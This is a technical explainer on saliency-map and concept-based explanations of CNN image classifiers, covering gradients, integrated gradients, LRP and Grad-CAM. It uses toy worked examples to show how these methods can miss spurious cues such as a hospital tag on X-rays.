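# Saliency maps and concept-based explanations of CNN decisions, and the spurious cues they miss

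## What does it mean to explain a CNN's decision?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns an image into scores, one for each class it can recognise, by sliding small grids of numbers over the image and combining the results through several layers. During training, an optimiser sets these numbers by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the scores fit the labels. Even if the network is very accurate, its users may not know why it gave a particular chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia.

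Explaining a decision matters because a network can reach the right answer from the wrong part of the image. If the hospital with the sickest patients also puts a tag on its X-rays, the tag predicts pneumonia and may be easier to detect than anything in the lungs. Researchers use two main families of methods to find out what a decision was based on. A saliency map (or heatmap) is an image-sized map that scores each pixel or region by its importance to one prediction. Concept-based methods link the prediction to a concept, a property people can understand such as "striped" or "has a ruler", through the network's internal responses. In both families, the importance score is called attribution.

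CNNs remain the backbone of most software that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy, according to Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, and they dominate on low-power microcontrollers, according to Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*. Transformers, a newer design that compares all patches of an image with one another, have become the standard image encoder in models that combine vision and language, as Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) note in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*

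### From pixels to logits

The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs*, by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), show how a small CNN processes a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. The image is a 32 × 32 × 3 block of numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A filter is a smaller block of weights, here 5 × 5 × 3. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 image values underneath, sums the products and adds one more number, the bias. The filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down (32 − 5 + 1 = 28), so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of responses, called a feature map. Each filter produces its own feature map, so six filters produce six.

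The network then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative response with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

The second layer takes the six feature maps as input. Its ten 5 × 5 × 6 filters produce ten 24 × 24 maps, and each number in them depends on a 9 × 9 patch of the original picture. The patches grow with each layer, so deeper filters can respond to larger things. First-layer filters often end up responding to edges at various angles and to contrasts between colours. Li and colleagues give eyes and letters as examples of what deeper filters respond to.

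Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling, a common type, divides each map into blocks, such as 2 × 2, and keeps only the largest number in each. Blocks of that size would reduce the ten maps to 12 × 12. Max pooling also discards the position of the strongest response within each block.

The final layer in this small example is linear. It takes the 10 × 12 × 12 = 1,440 remaining numbers, multiplies each by a weight particular to the class, and adds everything up with a bias. The total is the logit, the network's raw score for that class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

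$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes.

Explanations often start from a class's logit rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on saliency maps for CNNs, gives a reason: the probability of a class can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Suppose "pneumonia" has a logit of 2 and "healthy" a logit of 0, which makes the probability of pneumonia 0.88. If the healthy logit drops to −1, that probability rises to 0.95, although the pneumonia logit has not changed.

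### Gradients and activation space

If the whole network were one linear layer, its logit would be $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and the size of each weight in $w$ would show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep CNN is far from linear. Close to any one image $x_0$, though, a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + g \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

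The vector $g$ is the gradient of the logit. It has one entry for each input number (3,072 for the small image above), and each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when only that number changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues interpret the large entries as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most.

A toy network illustrates this. It takes two pixels, $p$ and $q$, and computes the logit $S = 2\max(0, p - q)$. At $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, the logit is 1 and the gradient is 2 for $p$ and −2 for $q$, so brightening $p$ by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02. If the two values are swapped, the ReLU outputs zero and both entries of the gradient are zero, but darkening $q$ to 0 would raise the logit to 0.6. The gradient describes only small changes to the current image, so it can miss the effect of a large change.

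Backpropagation computes the gradient one layer at a time, from the logit back to the pixels. A ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the position that had the largest value.

The backward pass can also stop at an inner layer, where it gives the sensitivity of the logit to each response in that layer. The first layer of the example has 6 × 28 × 28 = 4,704 responses. If each response is treated as a coordinate, the whole image is one point in a 4,704-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer. (One can also take just the six responses at a single grid position, which form a shorter vector that describes one patch of the image.) Moving along a direction $v$ in activation space raises some responses and lowers others in fixed proportions. For a small step, the logit changes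 at the rate $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is now the gradient with respect to that layer's responses. Many concept-based methods rest on the hope that some of these directions match ideas people have words for.

### Why test accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

A spurious cue is an image feature that predicts the label in a given dataset but has no meaningful connection to the task, like the hospital tag or a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a network that seems to recognise cows well but fails when the cows are not on grass.

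A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on new images of the same kind as its training images, whereas an overfitted network does badly on them. Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so accidental regularities in the data appear in both.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network on images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned location. The researchers note that a convolutional design would have ruled out this shortcut. But a convolutional network could still rely on the grass.

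In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 X-rays, half show pneumonia, and the tag appears on 90% of the pneumonia cases and 10% of the healthy ones. One network uses the lungs and is right 90% of the time in every group. Another uses only the tag.

| Group | Images | Correct by lungs | Correct by tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Healthy, tag | 50 | 45 | 0 |
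| Healthy, no tag | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **900** | **900** |

Both networks score 90%. On 1,000 images from a hospital where the tag is unrelated to illness, with 250 images for each combination of tag and illness, the first network still classifies 900 correctly, while the second classifies only 500 correctly, which is chance level.

The rows of the table expose the tag rule only to someone who already suspects the tag and has recorded which images carry it. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such group labels are rarely available in practice, and that validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlation as the training images. If the tag accompanied every pneumonia case and no healthy one, the two middle rows would be empty, the tag rule would score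 100%, and no way of dividing that test set could catch it. Explanations are of interest because they might show the tag to someone who never thought to look for it.

### What kind of explanation, and how good?

An explanation can be local, concerning one decision, or global, concerning the whole model. Simonyan and colleagues offered both. Their saliency map explains the classification of a single photograph, while their synthetic image, optimised to maximise a class's logit, depicts what the network associates with that class in general. Both kinds are useful for auditing a network for shortcuts, because a bright patch over the tag in one X-ray's saliency map might be a fluke of that X-ray, and finding a filter that responds to lettering does not show whether any diagnosis depends on it.

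Both of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that researchers compute them for an already trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build a model whose workings people can follow from the start. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, object that this requires special architectures, labels or training regimes, and doesn't help explain the ordinary networks already in wide use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified by the same tests as any post hoc method. They write about language models, where researchers had treated one component, the attention weights, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it.

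Those tests concern faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes and plausible if it looks sensible to people, and it can be either without being the other. For the network that uses only the tag, a saliency map that highlights the lungs would seem plausible to a radiologist but be unfaithful. A map with a single bright spot over the tag would be faithful, even though it would look broken. A developer who picks the method with the most sensible-looking maps may therefore pick one that doesn't show the network's reliance on the tag.

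People therefore cannot check faithfulness by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with human annotations, because annotations record what the model should have used. Such comparisons are still common, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) classifies them as measures of plausibility.

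An explanation can also improve users' decisions without showing how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlighted words looked sensible.

The remaining option is to test faithfulness indirectly. In an erasure test, the experimenter deletes the parts of the input with the highest attributions and checks whether the prediction changes. This assumes that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report that assumption without endorsing it, and there is little reason to expect it to hold in a deep network. They doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation is simpler than the network and has to lose something. They propose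 asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. That seems the right standard for shortcuts too, because a method that reliably exposes tags may be useless for some other cue. There is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

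### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

Achtibat and colleagues distinguish where in the image the evidence lies from what the evidence is. Even a perfectly faithful saliency map addresses only the first question, while concept-based methods mainly address the second.

One of their examples is a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For three people of very different ages, the saliency maps all highlight the region around the eyes. The researchers found that different internal features had contributed to each prediction: large irises and round eyes for "3 to 7", more visible eye white and eyebrows for "25 to 32", and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs for "60 and over". In another example, the map for a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, highlights the bird's head with its black eye and red stripe, but does not show whether the colour or the shape mattered.

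When a saliency map highlights the corner of an X-ray that contains a hospital tag, the location is almost enough to identify the cue, because little else is there. A spurious cue that occupies the same pixels as the object, such as a colour cast over the whole picture, is harder to identify. The map may highlight the object, just as it would for a network that had learned the task properly.

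## How do gradients turn a prediction into a saliency map?

Gradient methods all work backwards from a class's logit to the pixels, but they differ in how the signal passes through each layer and in what happens to it when it reaches the image. A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes the differences easy to see. It has two pixels with values from 0 to 1: $x_1$ is bright if the object is in the picture, and $x_2$ is bright if a tag is. Its logit is

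$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

The object adds up to 1 to the logit. The tag adds nothing until its brightness passes 0.5, and up to 1.5 after that. The logit is 2.5 for an image with both, (1, 1), but 1 for an image without the tag, (1, 0). The classifier relies heavily on the tag, which is a spurious cue, and a useful saliency map should show that.

### The plain gradient

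Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a logit. A single backward pass gives three gradient entries for each colour pixel, and they keep the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

where $k$ runs over red, green and blue. They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 ImageNet competition. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had never received any information about where objects were. So the maps do tend to fall on objects, at least roughly.

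For the toy image (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 3). The tag gets three times the attribution of the object, which exaggerates its contribution to the logit (1.5 against 1) but does draw attention to it. For (1, 0), the input to the ReLU is −0.5, so the ReLU passes no gradient to the tag and the gradient is (1, 0). The map highlights only the object. A classifier that uses only the object, $f = x_1$, would produce the same map, yet adding the tag to this image would raise the toy model's logit from 1 to 2.5.

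The gradient is correct here, because brightening $x_2$ slightly would not change the output. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. An auditor has a third question, which is whether the classifier would use a tag if there were one.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

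In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead wanted to know what pattern in an image had activated a particular unit deep inside a CNN. Their method, deconvolution, passes the image forward, sets every other response in the chosen layer to zero, and works back towards the pixels by repeating three steps. It first undoes the pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, using locations recorded on the forward pass (the "switches"). It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in reverse.

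One of their feature maps responded strongly to nine image patches that seemed to have little in common. The deconvolved pictures showed that it was responding to grass in the background. This example illustrates the method's use well, but it concerns one feature map and does not show that any classification depended on grass.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution differs from backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the backward signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative, while deconvolution ignores that input and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative.

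*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation after deconvolution failed to produce recognisable structures from the higher layers of a CNN without max pooling. Without max pooling, there were no switches to tie the backward pass to the image. Guided backpropagation applies both blocking rules at once. In the table, $z$ is the ReLU's input on the forward pass and $R$ is the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. The last column uses −3 in place of the toy classifier's 3, so that the tag counts against the class.

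| Method | $R$ passes if | Tag's value at (1, 1) | Tag's value at (1, 0) | At (1, 1), with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $z > 0$ | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Deconvolution | $R > 0$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $z > 0$ and $R > 0$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three methods, only deconvolution marks the tag at (1, 0), and it does so because the toy classifier has no pooling. Without pooling switches, deconvolution returns (1, 3) for every image, so its map depends only on the classifier.

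The last column illustrates that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation can identify a negative influence on the output. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this a clear drawback. If a hospital tag lowers the logit for "healthy", it can disappear from a guided map of that logit. Springenberg and colleagues note that their method does not compute a true gradient.

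### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations in *SmoothGrad*. The network may really use those pixels, or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any single image means little.

To look into the second possibility, they took an image and moved it a tiny distance in a random direction, so little that the start and end looked identical to a person. The classification stayed correct all the way, but the gradient entries for a single pixel changed considerably. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

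$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The toy classifier's gradient jumps at one point. It is 0 when the tag's brightness is 0.48 and 3 when the brightness is 0.52, although the two images look identical. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad would give about 1.3 and 1.7, which makes much more sense for such similar images.

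However, averaging gradients over noisy copies does little for the image without a tag. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. At (1, 0), even 20% noise raises the tag pixel above 0.5 in only about 0.6% of copies, so the tag's average gradient is roughly 0.02, compared with 1 for the object.

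The evidence for SmoothGrad was also visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged its maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. A coherent map looks plausible, but if a network did rely on scattered pixels, smoothing could hide that. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that SmoothGrad introduces noise because some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range. At (1, 1), where both toy pixels are at their maximum, half of the values sampled for each pixel would be too high.

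### From sensitivity to contribution

A gradient entry of 3 for the tag is a slope, and slopes don't have to add up to anything in particular. If the question is how much of the 2.5 came from the tag, a natural first attempt is to multiply each pixel's gradient by its value:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model without a bias, this gives each pixel's exact contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, report that gradient times input began as a way of sharpening maps, but they think the multiplication has a deeper justification. A plain gradient is a local attribution, concerned with tiny changes around the image. Multiplying by the input turns it into what they call a global attribution, an estimate of a feature's effect relative to a baseline, here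 zero. (This "global" still concerns one prediction, not the whole model.)

Smilkov and colleagues had two reservations about multiplying the gradient by the input. An edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none, so some of the map's sharpness may come from the photograph alone. And if black has the value 0, black pixels always get zero attribution, so the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network correctly recognises the ball.

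At (1, 1), gradient times input gives (1, 3), which sums to 4, while the logit is only 2.5. The difference comes from the toy classifier's threshold, a bias of −0.5 inside the ReLU, which a weight of 3 turns into −1.5. In a ReLU network without biases, the attributions would sum exactly to the logit, as the 2017 tutorial shows. FullGrad, a method by Srinivas and Fleuret that Wang and colleagues describe, keeps the −1.5 as a separate term, so the total matches the logit (4 − 1.5 = 2.5). Drawing the map still requires a choice about where in the image to put the −1.5.

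### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a worse failure, called saturation. Their example is the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output. Similarly, a tag's effect could level off once the tag is bright enough, and a plain gradient would then miss it even if it decided the prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the product is still zero.

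Their remedy is to look at the gradient along a whole path. One chooses a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of evidence, and changes it gradually into the real image $x$ along a straight line. Each pixel's attribution is its average gradient on the way, multiplied by how far the pixel moved:

$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

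For the toy image (1, 1) and the black baseline (0, 0), the picture at stage $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The object's gradient is always 1, while the tag's gradient is 0 for $\alpha$ below 0.5 and 3 above it, so it averages 1.5. The attributions are therefore (1, 1.5), which is exactly what the object and the tag contribute.

They sum to 2.5, and this is no accident. Integrated gradients always satisfy completeness:

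$$\sum_i A_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Users can also check the arithmetic using completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right answer. With only five equally spaced steps (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the tag's attribution would be 1.8 and the total would be 2.8, so the user would know to use more steps.

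Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among pixels. Suppose a different classifier needs both cues and computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$ for the object and $x_2 = 3$ for the tag. On the straight line from (0, 0), the object is always the smaller of the two, so it gets all the credit, even though removing the tag would bring the score down to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give this function as an example (without the object and the tag) and note that another method, Shapley–Shubik, would give each feature half, because it averages over the orders in which the features could be switched on. They admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but that does not settle the division here because the two features have different values.

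### What counts as absence?

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline, since it contains no objects and gets a score near zero. With this baseline, black pixels get zero attribution, as they do with gradient times input, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Black lettering on an X-ray would not show up in the map, however much the network depended on it.

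Other baselines have also been popular, and the toy classifier shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. Each entry lists the attributions for the object and the tag, in that order.

| Baseline | Image with tag, (1, 1) | Image without tag, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
| Grey, (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| Object and tag, (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1.5) |
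| Average over (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.5, −0.75) |

All eight results satisfy completeness. None is a miscalculation, because each explains why the logit is higher or lower than the logit for a different baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that, for models of physical systems, an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear what is being compared. But a reader who sees only the finished map may not know which baseline was used.

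The third row is the most interesting for shortcuts because it shows that a gradient method can reveal the tag in an image that doesn't contain it, provided the baseline does. The untagged image has a lower logit than the tagged baseline because it has no tag, so the map has −1.5 where the tag would have been. The fourth row also reveals the tag, but without anyone having to pick out a tagged image. It uses expected gradients, which averages the attributions over many baselines, typically drawn from the data. If all the baselines happen to be untagged, the tag's attribution at (1, 0) goes back to zero.

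A baseline can also be chosen according to the class being explained. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains the classification of tissue slides by comparing patches from tumour slides with patches from slides without tumours. An all-zero baseline could carry an unintended meaning for the model, and the dataset's average tended to favour the more common class. The toy arithmetic suggests that an opposite-class baseline should expose a tag well if it appears on only one class of image, and poorly if the baseline image also carries it.

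The choice of baseline has a large effect on real CNNs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18 CNN. Its measure, DiffID, gives higher scores to maps whose top-ranked pixels affect the prediction most when inserted or deleted. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from baseline to image, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. It is less sensitive to the baseline, but the user still has to decide what to compare the image with. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the baseline defines what "absence" means, and a straight line from a black image also passes through images unlike the training data, where the network's gradients may be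 arbitrary.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also wanted to divide a prediction among the pixels, but without requiring a second image or even a classifier that has gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and hands it down layer by layer. The guiding principle is conservation, which requires every layer's relevance to add up to the same total:

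$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Many ways of dividing relevance satisfy conservation, so LRP also needs a rule for dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs. The basic rule divides it in proportion to each input's contribution. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ (its response times the connecting weight) to unit $j$, whose total input including the bias is $z_j$, then unit $i$ receives the fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ of $R_j$.

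At (1, 1), the toy classifier starts with 2.5 to distribute. The object receives 1 and the ReLU unit receives 1.5, the amounts they supplied. The ReLU unit's share then goes to the tag pixel. The pixel supplied 1 to the unit, but the bias of −0.5 reduced the unit's total to 0.5, so the pixel's fraction is 1/0.5 = 2 and it receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The result is (1, 3), which sums to 4 instead of 2.5. Conservation fails because of the bias, which Bach and colleagues' formulas allow.

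The fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ can also become enormous if $z_j$ is close to zero. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

An epsilon of 0.1 at the ReLU unit would reduce the tag's relevance from 3 to 2.5. The epsilon absorbs the difference.

Gradient times input also gave (1, 3). Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule and gradient times input agree, apart from the effect of epsilon, in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so for ordinary ReLU CNNs the epsilon rule is less of an alternative to gradients than it appears.

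The alpha-beta rule is a real departure. It handles positive and negative inputs separately:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

(Later papers often write a minus sign before $\beta$ and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive inputs receive relevance. The negative bias drops out, the tag receives the full 1.5, and the result is (1, 1.5), the same as integrated gradients from a black baseline. But the map of a positive logit then contains no negative evidence.

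Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. This is easy to reproduce with the alpha-beta rule. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the object's term $x_1$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Building the toy classifier that way leaves its output unchanged, but the rule with $\alpha = 1$ now gives (0.71, 1.79). Whether this matters depends on what one wants to explain, but it should trouble anyone who cares only about which cue drives the prediction.

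An image has no single LRP map, either, because the map depends on the propagation rule. The 2017 tutorial reports that $\alpha = 2$ worked well for one CNN, CaffeNet, while $\alpha = 1$ was more stable for the deeper GoogLeNet. It suggests trying several rules and keeping the one that scores best on a test of map quality. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the rule varies with the type of model. None of the rules discussed here assigns any relevance to the tag in the image (1, 0), because the ReLU unit's response is zero and so it receives no relevance to pass down.

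### From numbers to colours

Turning the attributions into a picture can hide a cue that they contain. For example, the empty corner of the untagged image received −1.5 when the baseline had a tag. A map with separate colours for positive and negative values would show that something about that corner lowered the logit. A map of absolute values would show a bright patch there, which a reader might well dismiss as noise because the corner is empty. A map that sets negative values to zero would show black there.

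The signs of attributions can be informative in real images too. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Attributions were positive at the edges of lesions and negative inside them, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. A map of absolute values could have made the edges and interiors look equally important.

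Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute values of gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, probably because the sign of a gradient depends on the surroundings. Darkening a dark ball on a bright background and brightening a white ball on a dark one both help the network detect a ball. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their data, the positive gradients were meaningful by themselves.

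The three colour channels also need to be combined. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, while LRP users usually add the channels up. If a network responds to a reddish tint, a pixel might have +2 for red and −2 for green, which would give 2 by the first method and 0 by the second. The brightness scale matters too, because a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues warn that without a cap on these values, for instance at the 99th percentile, the map may come out almost entirely black.

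## How do activation maps and masking locate the evidence?

Gradient methods trace a logit back to the pixels. Activation maps stop at the last convolutional layer, where the responses still form a grid over the image but represent larger features than edges. Masking methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes, without using anything inside the network.

### Class activation mapping

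Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for CNNs with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, these networks apply global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average response, and then a single linear layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects that map to class $c$. Leaving out the bias, and the division by the number of positions (which only rescales the weights), the logit is

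$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

Swapping the two sums doesn't change the total, but the inner sum now gives each position's contribution to the logit. These contributions form the class activation map, which a program enlarges to the size of the image. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

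Many popular CNNs ended in several fully connected layers instead. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these, add the pooling and the linear layer, and train the network further, which usually lowered classification accuracy by 1% to 2%. The map then explains the altered network, which may not rely on the same cues as the original.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the surgery by taking the weights from gradients. Their method computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every response in the last convolutional layer and averages it over the $Z$ positions of each feature map:

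$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and applies a ReLU:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

In a network built for CAM, the gradient is $w^c_k$ at every position, so its average is also $w^c_k$, and the two methods give the same map except for the ReLU.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 positions. $A^1$ has a 1 in the top left, $A^2$ has a 2 in the bottom right, and their weights are 0.5 and −1:

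$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU keeps the 0.5 in the top left and removes the −2 in the bottom right, which is evidence against the class. In a CAM network, the logit would be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, but the finished map shows only the weaker evidence for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other objects, and without it the maps located objects less well. To recover the evidence against the class, they reverse the sign of the gradients, which here gives a map with 2 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere.

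Averaging the gradients can also hide a cue. For example, a feature map might respond to lettering, and the network's later layers might raise the pneumonia score for lettering in the top left corner but slightly lower it for lettering elsewhere. If the map has four positions, the gradient might be 3 in the corner and −1 at the other three. The average is then zero, so Grad-CAM drops the whole feature map, even if a tag in the corner decided the prediction. This cannot happen in a CAM network, because the gradient is the same at every position.

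### Why the map is coarse

VGG-16, a CNN that Selvaraju and colleagues used, has 14 × 14 positions in its last convolutional layer for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each position stands for 16 × 16 pixels. Bilinear upsampling fills in the pixels between positions by blending neighbouring values, which makes the map look smooth but adds no information. Resolution affects how well the map locates objects. When Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers of GoogLeNet, which enlarged its grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14, the error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%.

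To sharpen their maps, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply them by the output of guided backpropagation. In their test, 43 online workers had to identify which of two objects in a photograph each map was meant to highlight. They were right 61% of the time with the combined map and 44% with guided backpropagation alone, so even the combined map was often unclear.

The response at a position in a late layer also depends on much more than the square of pixels it stands for. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measured how far a cue's influence spreads in CNNs and vision transformers. They ran a network on an image and on a copy without the cue. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the responses at the cue's location with those from the copy and measured how much of the cue's effect on the logit this removed. For example, if a tag raises a logit from 1 to 2.5 and the replacement lowers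 it to 1.3, the replacement has removed 80% of the effect. In early layers, the replacement removed much of the effect. In deeper layers, the difference between the two runs spread beyond the cue's location, until replacing the responses there no longer removed much of the effect. A bright cell in a late feature map may therefore be responding to something outside the pixels it stands for.

### Occlusion

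Zeiler and Fergus took a more direct approach. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. The attribution of a patch $p$ is the drop in the output when the square covers it:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when a square mask covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so an auditor who looked only at that feature map would have suspected the wrong cue.

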